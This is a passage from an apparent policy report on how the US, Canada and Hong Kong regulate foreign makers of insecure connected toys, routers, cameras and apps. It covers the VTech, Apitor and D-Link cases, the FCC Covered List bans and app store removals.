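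On the American side, the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 made this possible by allowing the FTC to share confidential information with foreign authorities pursuing similar cases and to help them investigate. The case also easily met Canada's condition for sharing information, since both countries require companies to protect personal data. In 2020 Congress extended the SAFE WEB Act to 30 September 2027, and the FTC will lose these powers then unless Congress renews it again.

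Cooperation also saved Canada some work. Brent Homan, who ran the Canadian office's private-sector investigations, told Hulefeld that Canada did not need a separate compliance agreement because VTech had made binding commitments to the FTC. He described the American audits as annual, but the order requires them only every two years.

The American order covers the two companies only as far as they sell to consumers in the United States. VTech's Canadian subsidiary is not a party to it, and Canada's commissioner cannot enforce it. Canadian children probably benefit anyway, because VTech has little reason to run a secure version of Learning Lodge for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else.

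VTech's home regulator, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (the PCPD), had the easiest access to the company's head office. On 1 December 2015 it opened a compliance check to find out whether VTech had taken suitable precautions (PCPD, 2015). Hong Kong law did not require VTech to report the breach. If the commissioner found a violation, he could order the company to correct it, and only disobeying that order was an offence. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a fine of HK$50,000, or about US$6,400. In its 2017–18 annual report, the PCPD noted that it could not impose fines itself, as many foreign data protection authorities could.

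The PCPD does not appear to have published the result of its check. The Canadian report names Hong Kong's commissioner as a partner in the investigation but does not explain what he contributed. The American penalty was about 100 times Hong Kong's maximum fine, so it made sense for the FTC to take the lead.

The PCPD could sometimes get results by referring a case to a regulator abroad. Its *Privacy Complaints Appear to Start to Stabilise Generally* (2017) describes a London exhibition of pictures taken from unsecured webcams in Hong Kong. The PCPD referred the matter to the British privacy regulator, and the artist agreed to obscure people's faces and stop selling prints.

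### The security changes and later compliance

The Canadian commissioner found the complaint "well-founded and resolved", meaning that VTech had broken the law but had since fixed the problem. The company had begun regular testing for weaknesses and a programme of software updates. It had given fewer staff administrator access and stopped local administrators from moving freely between networks. It now encrypted data sent through its websites and apps, protected stored data better and monitored traffic leaving its network. A new security policy provided for a governance board, annual staff training and annual risk assessments.

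These changes closely match the weaknesses the intruder had exploited, but the commissioner's evidence for the changes came largely from VTech. The company's lawyers had commissioned the forensic investigation, and the office also drew on its own research and its contacts with the other regulators. The report does not mention whether the office tested the repaired systems. Part of the office's confidence came from the audits the American order would require.

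The order cannot have caused most of these improvements. VTech reopened the main functions of Learning Lodge on 23 January 2016, almost two years before the settlement, and asked existing customers to change their passwords and give parental consent. It never reopened Planet VTech or the other suspended websites. The Canadian report attributes the security work partly to VTech's own response to the breach and partly to pressure from regulators. The investigations probably pushed VTech to do more than it would have done alone, and the order mainly made the changes compulsory for 20 years.

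Outsiders can't easily tell whether VTech has kept its side of the agreement. VTech had to send the FTC only the first assessment automatically, around September 2018. It keeps the later ones, which each cover two years, and must hand them over within ten days if the FTC asks. Four of those two-year periods should have ended by late 2026, but neither VTech nor the FTC appears to have published an assessment. A privacy statement from VTech (2023) gives contact details for a data protection officer in Hong Kong, so it at least has someone responsible for privacy requests.

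## Apitor and D-Link: a maker that could not pay and a maker that fought

VTech had an American subsidiary and could easily afford its penalty. Apitor Technology, a toy maker in Shenzhen, apparently had no office in the United States and convinced the FTC that it could not pay a fine. It still agreed to an American court order in 2025. D-Link, a Taiwanese company that sells routers and internet cameras, had a California subsidiary that fought the FTC for two and a half years, while the parent company got out of the case in about four months.

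### How a toy robot collected locations

Apitor makes kits for children aged 6 to 14 to build robots and learn to program them. Americans bought the kits on Amazon, where one model's listing in April 2024 showed more than 100 sales in the past month. To control the robot, a child needed a free app called Apitor Kit.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed on the FTC's behalf, describes how the app asked for location access on Android phones. When a child tried to connect to the robot, the app displayed a message that it needed the phone's location to make the Bluetooth connection, with two buttons, "Not Now" and "Settings". A family that refused permission could not connect to the robot it had bought.

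Apitor's app also included JPush, a software development kit (SDK) from the Chinese company Jiguang, also known as Aurora Mobile. An SDK is ready-made code that developers can use instead of writing a feature, such as push notifications, themselves. Jiguang's privacy policy let it use location data for advertising and share the data with other companies. Once a user granted permission, the app sent the phone's precise location to JPush's servers in the background. The department thought this had probably happened to thousands of children.

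In its privacy policy, Apitor promised to comply with COPPA. The policy listed data the company might collect from children, such as the programs they wrote and the time they spent in the app, but did not mention location or Jiguang. A parent could have found out about them only by learning which components the app contained and reading the policy of a company they had probably never heard of.

The government did not allege that Apitor ever looked at the locations or earned anything from them. The company may have wanted only push notifications and never checked what else the component did.

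### The claim against Apitor

Carelessness of that kind is no defence under the FTC's COPPA Rule. A company is responsible for data its service provider collects, and for data it lets someone else collect from its users when it benefits from that collection. In its single claim, the department alleged that Apitor had not notified parents, had left the location data out of its online policy and had not obtained parental consent.

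The law firm Reed Smith's *It's All About the Kids* points out that no claim dealt specifically with the JPush relationship, though the FTC opened its press release with the "third party in China". COPPA has no rule against sending data to China, so the violation would have been the same if the component had come from a California company.

To obtain a penalty, the government also had to show that Apitor knew, or should have known, that the law prohibited its conduct. It used Apitor's privacy policy as evidence. The policy promised to follow COPPA, so the company presumably knew about the law.

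The department filed the case in the federal court for northern California. In its complaint, it linked the case to the area through Google, which has its headquarters in Santa Clara County and runs the Play Store, where families had downloaded the app. Those facts don't prove that an American court had power over a company in Shenzhen, but nobody had to argue the point, because Apitor cooperated. It hired an American lawyer, waived formal delivery of the court papers and, for this case only, admitted the facts that gave the court jurisdiction.

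### What the order can compel

A federal judge signed the order on 29 September 2025, less than four weeks after the government filed the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) permanently bars Apitor from collecting children's data without notice and consent. Apitor had 60 days to delete the personal information of everyone who had used the Android app, unless it notified the parents and obtained their consent. It then had to swear that it had complied and state how many parents had agreed, refused or not replied.

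Apitor also had to send the FTC a sworn compliance report after a year, and the FTC can demand documents and testimony on 14 days' notice. The terms on corporate changes and undercover checks match VTech's.

Unlike VTech, Apitor does not have to hire an independent assessor. The FTC can check some of Apitor's conduct from San Francisco by installing the app on a phone and watching where the data goes. It can't check from there whether Apitor deleted its old records, so it depends on a sworn statement from the company, which is in Shenzhen. American prosecutors would struggle to punish a false statement.

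The order also imposed a $500,000 civil penalty but suspended all of it, based on a financial statement that Apitor signed on 5 June 2025. If a court finds that Apitor hid an asset or materially misstated its value, the full amount becomes due with interest. Reed Smith notes that a company that was truthful about its finances will never pay anything.

The condition covers only those accounts, so the $500,000 does not become due if Apitor collects children's locations again or if its robots sell well enough that it can pay. The government could still go back to court over a breach of the order, and the FTC would then not have to prove the facts in the original complaint again. But the government would be pursuing a company with little money and no known American assets.

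In a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2025), the FTC argued that the penalty and the other terms would deter other companies, but that is hard to believe when nobody expects to collect the penalty. The Record's *FTC fines toy manufacturer for allowing Chinese third-party to collect kids' data* reported that the FTC announced a $10 million COPPA penalty against Disney on the same day. A small seller in Shenzhen who read both announcements could reasonably conclude that American children's privacy law is expensive mainly for American companies.

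Still, the FTC probably gave up very little. Insisting on the money would have left it with an American judgment for a civil penalty, which courts abroad generally refuse to enforce. By suspending the penalty, it got Apitor's signed promise to change the app and the right to question the company for years.

Apitor's only public explanation for signing was that it wanted to avoid the time and expense of a lawsuit. The Record found no press contact on Apitor's website and got no reply from its support portal. The most likely reason is that Apitor sold through Amazon and distributed its app through Google, and did not want to lose either. The order binds Apitor's staff and agents, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who has actual notice of it. It is debatable whether that could include Amazon. But if Apitor ignored the order and the FTC sent Amazon a copy, Amazon would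 have good reason to remove the robots without waiting for a judge to decide.

### The component's supplier

Jiguang was not a party to the case. Apitor must delete the data it holds, but the app had sent the locations to Jiguang's servers, and Jiguang never agreed to delete anything. The order's wording on active concert might also cover Jiguang, but the FTC would have to show that Jiguang knew of the order and was helping Apitor break it. Even if the FTC showed that, it would still be dealing with another Chinese company, one that had not agreed to appear in an American court.

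According to the FTC, Apitor must make sure that any third-party software it uses complies with COPPA. This requirement covers JPush in Apitor's app, but other children's apps that contain JPush are unaffected until somebody investigates them.

Under COPPA, a service that collects data from users of someone else's children's app counts as directed to children itself if it has actual knowledge that it is doing so. The complaint did not allege that Jiguang knew it was getting data from a toy. After the publicity in September 2025, Jiguang could hardly deny knowing about Apitor, but the FTC would still have to prove that it knew about each of the other toy apps. A letter from the agency listing the apps might be enough to establish that knowledge, and would take little effort to send.

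For now, the FTC puts the burden on the companies that build the apps. Its guidance after the settlement told them to find out how their SDKs work and to read the suppliers' privacy policies. Reading the policy would have been enough here, because Jiguang's openly mentioned location. It would not work with a supplier whose policy was vague or false.

### D-Link's parent company leaves the case

In January 2017 the FTC sued D-Link Corporation in Taiwan and its subsidiary D-Link Systems in California over the security of their routers and cameras. Some camera software had a built-in login with "guest" as both the username and the password, which could give a stranger access to the live video. A flaw in the routers could let an attacker take control of them over the internet. D-Link's private signing key, which proves that software comes from D-Link, was available on a public website for six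 months. The company's phone app stored users' login details in readable text. D-Link had advertised its routers as "EASY TO SECURE".

The commissioners had voted 2–1 to sue. On 3 April the Taiwanese parent asked the court to dismiss the case against it for lack of jurisdiction. According to the law journal article *D-link Systems*, the parent argued that it had deliberately kept its operations separate from its American subsidiary, and that it only coordinated between the subsidiary and the Asian companies that made and tested the products.

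The FTC disagreed but did not press the argument to a ruling. *Taiwan Co. Escapes US Court In FTC Data Security Case* (Grande, 2017) reported that in May the FTC agreed to drop the parent and continue against the subsidiary. The Cause of Action Institute (2017), the non-profit that defended D-Link, described this as an instruction from the judge, but the judge later summarized it as an agreement between the parties. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the FTC could sue the parent again, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

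This left open whether a foreign maker can avoid American courts by leaving all its American business to a subsidiary. The FTC may have decided that it didn't need an answer, because the subsidiary sold the products to American customers and an order against it would cover most of what the agency wanted. Apitor had no such subsidiary, so it was in some ways easier to bring to court than a much larger company.

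### The missing victims

D-Link Systems then asked the judge, James Donato, to dismiss the entire complaint. It argued most broadly that Congress had never given the FTC authority over data security, and that the agency should at least have published clear standards before suing. Donato rejected both points in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss*, dated 19 September 2017. He reasoned that Congress had deliberately left the ban on unfair practices open-ended, and that an agency may develop its standards case by case.

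He nevertheless dismissed three of the FTC's six claims, and one of them was the most important. The FTC had argued that selling such insecure devices was an unfair practice in itself, whatever the advertising said. The law calls a practice unfair only if it passes three tests:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

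The claim failed on the injury test. The FTC had not identified one customer who had lost money, had files stolen or been watched through a camera. It had described only what an attacker could do, which Donato called "a mere possibility of injury at best". He found the lack of identified victims striking because the FTC said it had investigated thoroughly and that the flaws dated back to 2011. The FTC's earlier case against the hotel group Wyndham survived the same kind of challenge, and in that case the FTC could point to data thefts affecting hundreds of thousands of people and more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

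Somebody who logs in to a camera as "guest" may leave no trace that the owner would notice, so a rule that requires proof of victims is hard to satisfy for this kind of flaw. Still, six years is a long time for a serious flaw to produce no known victim. The German ban on Cayla and the case against Apitor avoided this problem because the laws behind them don't require proof of harm.

The other two claims also failed. One rested partly on a camera brochure with the word "SECURITY" in a corner. Donato thought no reasonable customer would read this as a promise of protection against hackers, since the product was a home security camera. Most of the other advertisements in the two claims were undated, so D-Link could not tell exactly what it was accused of.

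Three deception claims survived because the FTC had identified specific statements about security and explained why they were false. For these claims, it did not have to show that any customer had been hacked. Donato also suggested that the FTC could have repaired the unfairness claim by tying it to the advertising. The injury could then have been that thousands of people paid for a device less secure than D-Link had promised.

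### Two settlements without a fine

The case continued for almost two more years, until D-Link Systems and the FTC settled in July 2019. The company must run a security programme that includes testing products before release, updating their software automatically and accepting reports of flaws from outside researchers. An independent assessor approved by the FTC must examine the programme every two years for ten years, and must base the findings on specific evidence, not just on what D-Link's managers say.

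D-Link can also satisfy the requirement by getting certified under an international standard for secure product development. This gives the company a clear target, but the certification doesn't count if D-Link misleads the assessor.

Cause of Action Institute's *Court Approves Consent Agreement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems* (2019) stressed that D-Link paid nothing and was not found liable, and that the order does not restrict its advertising. It also said that D-Link was merely continuing its existing security programme.

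Avoiding a payment was less of a victory for D-Link than it sounds, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can, however, seek penalties immediately for violations of the COPPA Rule. ASUS, another Taiwanese router maker, also paid nothing when it settled in February 2016, though its case was much worse. The FTC alleged that in February 2014 hackers had accessed more than 12,900 customers' storage devices through flaws in ASUS routers. Every router had "admin" as its default username and password, and the tool that checked for updates often told owners that their software was current when it wasn't.

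ASUS accepted 20 years of audits, twice as long as D-Link's assessments, and its order also covers what it may say about security. Fighting seems to have won D-Link somewhat lighter terms, but ASUS, with 12,900 recorded victims, had less reason to risk a trial. The important difference for anyone regulating from abroad is that ASUSTeK Computer, the Taiwanese company itself, signed the ASUS settlement. The D-Link order binds only the Californian subsidiary, which has to obtain secure products from its suppliers in Asia.

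### State lawsuits in 2026

State attorneys general have since brought cases against makers with links to China under state laws on deceptive trade practices. King & Spalding's *Texas Attorney General Intensifies DTPA Enforcement Against Companies with Alleged Chinese Affiliations* (2026) describes a coordinated series of these suits in Texas. The Florida Attorney General's Office says the state took action against Contec over possible cybersecurity risks.

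The most instructive target is TP-Link, which has a large share of the American home router market. Texas sued it in February 2026. Florida, Iowa, Montana and Nebraska followed on 13 October (Neenan, 2026, *Four States Suing Major Router Manufacturer Over China Ties*). The four states allege that TP-Link hid its links to a Chinese company and promoted its routers as secure although they had flaws that exposed customers to attacks (Law360, *4 States Accuse TP-Link Of China Ties, Insecure Routers*).

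The defendant is TP-Link Systems, a Californian company that separated from its former Chinese parent, TP-Link Technologies. The company says that it is independent and that its routers for the American market come from Vietnam, according to Telecompaper's *TP-Link faces legal action in four US states over alleged China links*. In Texas Scorecard's *Texas Sues TP-Link for Allowing China Access to Americans' Devices*, a spokesperson says that neither the Chinese government nor the Communist Party controls the company, its products or its user data. Texas argues that assembly in Vietnam changes little because TP-Link's ownership and supply chain are still tied to China and so bring it under Chinese data laws, according to Engadget's *Texas AG sues TP-Link over purported connection to China* (2026).

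The states avoided both obstacles the FTC met in the D-Link case. Because they sued an American company, they will not have to argue about jurisdiction over a parent in Asia. Because they accuse it of misleading customers, they may not need to find anyone whose router was hacked, if their courts reason as Donato did. Texas can easily show a local connection, since Best Buy and Walmart sell the routers in the county where it sued. Bloomberg Government's *TP-Link Sued by Texas in First of Several China Spying Suits* reports that Texas is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 where the customer is 65 or older. If a court counted each router as a violation, the total would be very large.

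The approach's weakness is that it depends on having an American company to sue. If a Chinese maker sold the same router directly from Shenzhen and was open about where it came from, the states could not accuse it of deception about the router's origin, and they would have no American company to collect from.

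## Chinese cameras and American radio approval

The state lawsuits against TP-Link depend on there being an American company to sue. But a camera that gives off radio signals needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio and telecoms regulator, even if it ships straight from a Chinese factory. The FCC has refused to approve any new model from Hikvision or Dahua, two Chinese makers of security cameras, since November 2022, and it needed no fine or foreign court to do so.

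### How approval works

Section 302 of the Communications Act lets the FCC regulate devices whose radio energy could interfere with other equipment, which includes anything with wi-fi or Bluetooth. It also forbids importing, selling, offering for sale or shipping a device that does not meet the FCC's rules. The maker of a wireless camera normally has it tested in a laboratory and then applies to a private certification body, which grants approval on the FCC's behalf. The approved model gets a number called an FCC ID. Suppliers can declare compliance themselves for some equipment that poses less risk of interference.

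The FTC had to take VTech, Apitor and D-Link to court, but a maker that needs radio approval has to apply to the FCC. If the FCC refuses or delays, the maker loses sales and has to go to court itself. An American importer or shop that sells an unapproved camera also breaks the law, so the FCC can act against the seller even if the maker never responds.

The radio tests check for interference, so a camera with "guest" as its password could pass them. Before 2022, the FCC did not refuse approval because of who made a device.

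### The Covered List

The FCC first acted against Chinese equipment through its subsidies. In November 2019 it restricted the use of federal support for equipment from companies it considered a security threat. Congress soon wrote similar limits into the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which created the Covered List of equipment and services that pose "an unacceptable risk" to national security or to Americans' safety. The FCC publishes the list but can add to it only after a finding from Congress or a government body responsible for national security.

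Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua were on the list from March 2021. A listing then restricted only what federal money could buy, so a shop could still buy a Hikvision camera with its own money. In June 2021 the FCC proposed to refuse approval to listed equipment. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021, which became law that November, cited the proposal by its docket number and gave the FCC a year to adopt final rules.

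According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the November 2022 order barred all telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE from approval. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, it covered only equipment used for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. In principle, Hikvision could still sell a new camera to a florist. But the FCC first had to approve the company's plan for keeping its cameras out of the forbidden uses, and by June 2026 it had not approved a plan from anyone, so the partial ban has worked as a complete ban on new models.

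### Hikvision and Dahua in court

The American subsidiaries of Hikvision and Dahua challenged the order. In Communications Litigation Today's *Dahua, Hikvision Raise FCC Deference Issues in 'Covered List' Appeal* (2023), they argue that the FCC exceeded its powers and misdefined critical infrastructure. They also say they have no contact with the people who use their cameras, because they sell through independent dealers, mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. That may well be true of everyday use, but a company that writes a camera's software can leave a way into the camera without dealing with the person who owns it.

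The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, ruled on 2 April 2024 that Congress had confirmed the contents of the list when it passed the Secure Equipment Act, so the companies could no longer argue that their products did not belong there. But it agreed with them that the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure was too broad, because it covered anything "connected to" such infrastructure. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the judges said the definition could cover coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners. The court struck it out and told the FCC to write another.

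Hikvision gained little from winning that point. The FCC said it could not review anyone's plan until it had a new definition, and it did not adopt one until 22 July 2026. Communications Daily's *Hikvision Asks D.C. Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests* (2025) reports that Hikvision asked the court to make the FCC start processing its applications, and that the FCC opposed the request. The delay did the FCC very little harm, but it kept Hikvision from launching new models.

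### Older models and hidden parts

The FCC (2025) adopted further rules on 28 October 2025, and they took effect on 26 December. One stopped makers that were not on the list from getting approval for products containing a Huawei or Hikvision radio module, the ready-made part that connects a device to wi-fi or a mobile network. Another created a procedure for stopping the import and sale of listed equipment that the FCC had approved before the 2022 order.

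Hikvision sued again on 3 December 2025. It argued that the FCC has no power over national security and may judge equipment only by whether it causes radio interference. The government's lawyers replied in the FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026) that Congress had settled this in 2021, when it told the FCC to refuse listed equipment and left it free to deal with older approvals later. They added that Hikvision's argument would also make the ban on new models unlawful, a ban the court had already upheld.

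The government also said that Hikvision had sued too early, since the rule only set up a procedure. Hikvision said customers had been postponing projects since late 2025. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company had not named any of these customers, and that they had other reasons to hesitate, such as the 2022 order. The judges did not seem persuaded by Hikvision when they heard the case on 6 October 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

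By then the FCC had used the procedure. On 26 June 2026 it banned the import and sale of previously approved models of all equipment listed in 2024 or earlier, effective 16 July. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) records dealers' objections. Russell Electric & Security Services said that all its revenue came from Hikvision and that it had $28,000 of stock. Another objector had $500,000. The FCC answered that security outweighed these losses and that nobody had disputed the security concerns. It also refused a longer transition because it expected importers to use the time to flood the market.

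For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, however, the June ban covers only the uses named in the 2022 order. A dealer can still import a Hikvision camera approved in 2020 and sell it to a hairdresser, but Hikvision can't get its 2026 model approved for the same customer. This distinction does little for security, since the older camera is, if anything, more likely to have flaws that hackers already know about.

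In July 2026 the FCC extended the rule on radio modules to what it calls logic-bearing hardware, meaning chips and other parts that process data. It reasoned that a chip runs beneath a device's operating system, where antivirus software generally can't detect tampering. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, complained that the term was too vague for companies to know which products it covered. The rule took effect on 13 October. In *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, Smalley (2026) reported the first two refusals nine days later, for a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both used chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that advertises built-in face detection.

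This gives the FCC some influence over a component supplier that it can't reach directly. The FTC had no such influence over Jiguang, whose code was in Apitor's app. But the FCC decided not to cover software for now, so code like Jiguang's would pass. The agency had too little support for the idea and thought it would be hard to enforce.

### Online shops

In October 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that large online shops had removed several million listings for prohibited Chinese electronics. The number does not measure any drop in sales, because many listings can offer the same camera and sellers can repost deleted listings.

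The July 2026 order clarified that an online marketplace is marketing other sellers' goods if it lists, stores or advertises them or processes payments for them, and so breaks the rules if the goods lack approval. Companies that only carry parcels don't count as marketing the goods. With some exceptions, marketplaces must also show each certified device's FCC ID on the page where people buy it. Retailers said that the FCC had no authority to require this and asked for up to two years to prepare. eBay said that used and refurbished goods make up 40% of its sales. Many of these are probably hard to match to an FCC ID.

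### From named companies to whole categories

Until late 2025, every entry on the Covered List concerned particular companies. Since then, the list has also covered whole types of equipment because they are made outside the United States.

| Added | Equipment | Reason for listing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera for the security uses described above | Named company |
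| 2024 | Equipment with built-in security software from Kaspersky, a Russian company | Named company |
| 22 December 2025 | Communications and video surveillance equipment from DJI and other companies named in a defence law | Named company |
| 22 December 2025 | Drones and their critical parts | Made abroad |
| 23 March 2026 | Home routers | Made abroad |
| 28 July 2026 | Power inverters, and advanced robots such as humanoid and four-legged ones | Made abroad |

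The government also gave security reasons for the newer entries. For routers, it cited hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, in which attackers exploited weaknesses in home routers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The FCC approves new foreign-made routers only if the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants an exception. By the end of April 2026, Netgear, Adtran and Amazon had received time-limited exceptions for certain models. TP-Link has said in its defence that it makes its American routers in Vietnam, but the restriction covers routers made in any foreign country.

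The government has also had to correct the list several times. It removed toy drones in June 2026 and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, revised the definition of an inverter on 20 August, less than a month after adding inverters. The October 2025 rules barred makers from modifying listed equipment that the FCC had already approved, so adding routers to the list would have stopped their owners from getting security updates. The FCC had to waive the rule, and the waiver now runs until 2029.

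### Eken's doorbells

Eken Group, a Hong Kong company, sold video doorbells in the United States through Amazon, Walmart, Sears, Shein and Temu. It was not on the Covered List, and it had obtained more than 20 FCC approvals since 2014.

In early 2024 the American non-profit Consumer Reports (2024) found that Eken's doorbells exposed their owners' home IP addresses and wi-fi network names. The FCC later said that anyone near a doorbell could access its pictures in a few very simple steps. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wrote in *Letter to FCC re. Eken* (Office of Senator Rubio, 2024) that the devices also lacked FCC IDs. Eken held approvals, so the IDs may simply have been missing from the products.

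Walmart and Temu said they had stopped selling the doorbells Consumer Reports had identified, and Eken issued a software update to fix the flaws. These changes came before the FCC proposed any penalty, so publicity probably prompted them.

The FCC's Enforcement Bureau sent a formal letter with questions about the security of Eken's products to the American agent named in the company's applications. The FCC had required foreign and domestic applicants to name an agent since February 2023 because it had struggled to contact companies abroad. In 2016, for example, it fined C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese seller of signal jammers, $34.9 million. It tried to deliver the papers through China's official channel for foreign lawsuits, but got no answer and never received the money.

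An agent must have a physical address in the United States and agree in writing to accept legal papers. The applicant must keep an agent for at least a year after it stops importing and selling the product, or after any proceedings about the product end, whichever is later. Eken's agent had an address in Colorado, but according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Fines Chinese Smart Doorbell Company Over False Statements* (2024), it was a virtual mailbox that opened in 2018 and closed a year later, so the agent could not have received a letter there.

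The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (21 November 2024) proposed a $734,872 penalty against Eken for giving a false address in three applications and not answering the FCC's letter. The penalty did not cover selling a doorbell that strangers could look through, and the FCC did not know how many Eken had sold. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, also announced an audit of hundreds of approvals that named the same agent.

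A proposed penalty becomes payable only after a further order, and the FCC does not appear to have issued one. In a July 2026 notice about another company, the FCC (2026) still cited the Eken penalty as a proposal. Even a final penalty would probably be as hard to collect as the one against C.T.S.

The agent rule failed because nobody checked the address when Eken applied. A phone call or a registered letter before approval would have exposed the problem. The FCC has since asked for comments on requiring an American company to be legally liable for each certified device, which would be closer to the EU's rule for toys and radio equipment.

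### New brand names

A ban on named companies also gives them a reason to sell under other names. In 2025 reporters and drone hobbyists began to notice little-known brands whose drones and cameras looked like DJI's. *The Verge* reported in October that cameras from a company called Xtra copied DJI's hardware and contained DJI's code.

Between March and May 2026 the FCC sent questions to Xtra and seven drone sellers through their American agents. All eight had complied with the agent rule, at least on paper, but the FCC learned nothing because none of them answered properly.

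Much of the evidence in the FCC's *Seek Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) comes from hobby websites, YouTube videos and Reddit threads. The strongest evidence comes from the FCC's own files, which show that three of the sellers applied for approval with documents, such as antenna diagrams, that still carried the branding or names of companies named in the defence law. The certification bodies approved the products anyway.

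Selling a device under a new label gives a listed company little legal protection. The FCC looks at all the circumstances to decide who produced a device, and it treats the device as a listed company's product if that company did a substantial part of the design, manufacture or assembly. But relabeled devices are hard to find, because a new company and a new application cost little and the FCC has to investigate each brand separately.

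On 10 July 2026 the FCC put a hold on all eight companies' approvals, and a week later it proposed to ban the import and sale of models it had already approved. On 31 August it finalized a $25,000 fine against one of the companies, Cogito, for ignoring its letter, and issued similar orders against other sellers. The hold matters more than the fines because it works without the FCC having to collect any money, but it affects only the names the FCC already knows.

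XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones, did reply, through an American law firm. It asked for another 60 days to answer two questions, because Chinese export controls might forbid the answers and it wanted to check with China's Ministry of Commerce. The FCC said that a foreign government's ban was no excuse. A company in XAG's position, with its factory in China, may still have to choose which government to disobey.

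### Who made it, or what it does

Eken's doorbells had FCC approvals despite serious flaws, while a new Hikvision camera could be refused approval even if its security were excellent. The Covered List is based on who made a device or where, and the radio tests check for interference, so neither would have caught an insecure camera from an unlisted maker. The EU's security rules for connected devices, by contrast, apply regardless of the maker.

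Regulators have reasonable grounds for looking at who makes a device. The maker can send a camera new software after it passes a security test, so the test won't reassure a government that distrusts the maker. Tampering inside a chip is also very hard to find. The case is weaker for the newer entries on the list, which includes a router made in Vietnam by an American company but not an insecure one made in Texas.

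A listing also does not affect cameras that are already installed. The FCC considered cancelling old approvals outright, which could have made it illegal for people to keep using their own equipment, but decided against it, so customers may keep using what they bought legally. Hytera, which makes two-way radios, asked the FCC to exempt spare parts and replacements or to pay users to replace their equipment, and the FCC refused. Congress has paid telecoms companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks, but no such scheme exists for shops with Hikvision cameras.

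Canada instead targeted Hikvision's local subsidiary. On 27 June 2025 Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, announced that the government had ordered it to close after a national security review of the company's investment in the country. She also said federal departments would no longer buy Hikvision's products. Hikvision strongly disagreed and said the decision lacked a factual basis.

The order did not apply to Hikvision's companies outside Canada, and it did not forbid anyone to buy or use the cameras. Joly only encouraged Canadians to take note of the decision. An independent Canadian dealer could presumably still import new models, which an American dealer can't. Hikvision's American subsidiary, however, remains open and is still suing the FCC. With the Canadian company closed, the authorities there will have to write to the head office in Hangzhou if someone finds a dangerous flaw in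 cameras already installed in Canada.

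## App store removals, from dating apps to DeepSeek

Canada's order closed Hikvision's local company but left independent dealers free to sell its cameras. Apps don't have importers or dealers, and outside China most people install them from Apple's App Store or Google Play. A regulator that can't reach an app's developer can therefore try to persuade Apple and Google to stop supplying the app.

### What a store can stop

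Apple and Google have a local presence almost everywhere. In the EU, their Irish subsidiaries run the stores. Each company can remove an app from its German store and leave it in the Austrian one, and no one has to inspect parcels. Both already vet apps and remove those that break their own rules, so removals are routine. An app store also usually loses very little by dropping a free app, whereas a toy shop that drops a doll is left with the stock.

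Delisting an app stops new downloads and updates through the store, but installed copies keep working as long as the developer's servers support them. The developer's website also stays up, and a chatbot's website does nearly everything its app does. Android users can side-load the app, which means installing it from a file downloaded elsewhere. People who keep the app stop getting security fixes through the store, a problem similar to the one that led the FCC to waive its rule on changes to foreign-made routers.

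### Letters about children's apps

The FTC started with warning letters. In December 2014 its staff wrote to BabyBus, a Chinese developer whose free apps taught small children the alphabet and counting. The letter warned that several apps seemed to collect children's precise locations and pass them to advertising or analytics companies, which COPPA forbids without a parent's consent. The FTC published the letter, so the stores carrying the apps could read it too. It never announced a case against BabyBus, which grew into one of the largest publishers of children's apps.

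In April 2018 the FTC sent similar letters to China's Gator Group and Sweden's Tinitell, which made watches that let parents locate and call their children. The Norwegian Consumer Council had tested both companies' watches the year before. This time the FTC sent copies to Apple and Google, whose stores offered the companion apps, but it announced no removals or lawsuit. Early in 2019 the British security firm Pen Test Partners found that anyone with an account on Gator's web portal could make themselves an administrator and see where the children were. The system behind the portal served tens of thousands of watches under several brands.

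A letter had more effect in May 2019, when Apple and Google removed three dating apps, FastMeet, Meet24 and Meet4U, after the FTC wrote to their Ukrainian maker, Wildec. The apps officially excluded children under 13 but did not block users who gave a younger age, and adults could search for and contact them. The apps also collected photos and real-time locations. The FTC doesn't appear to have sued Wildec, and it had to ask parents to delete any copies already on their children's phones.

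The difference is probably that Wildec's fault was easier to see. Anyone at Apple could have checked the complaint about Wildec in a few minutes by signing up as a 12-year-old. Checking the complaint about Gator would have meant working out what the company collected and whether its notice to parents met the COPPA Rule. Also, no store wants to publicly defend a dating app that is open to 12-year-olds.

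### TikTok and the fine per user

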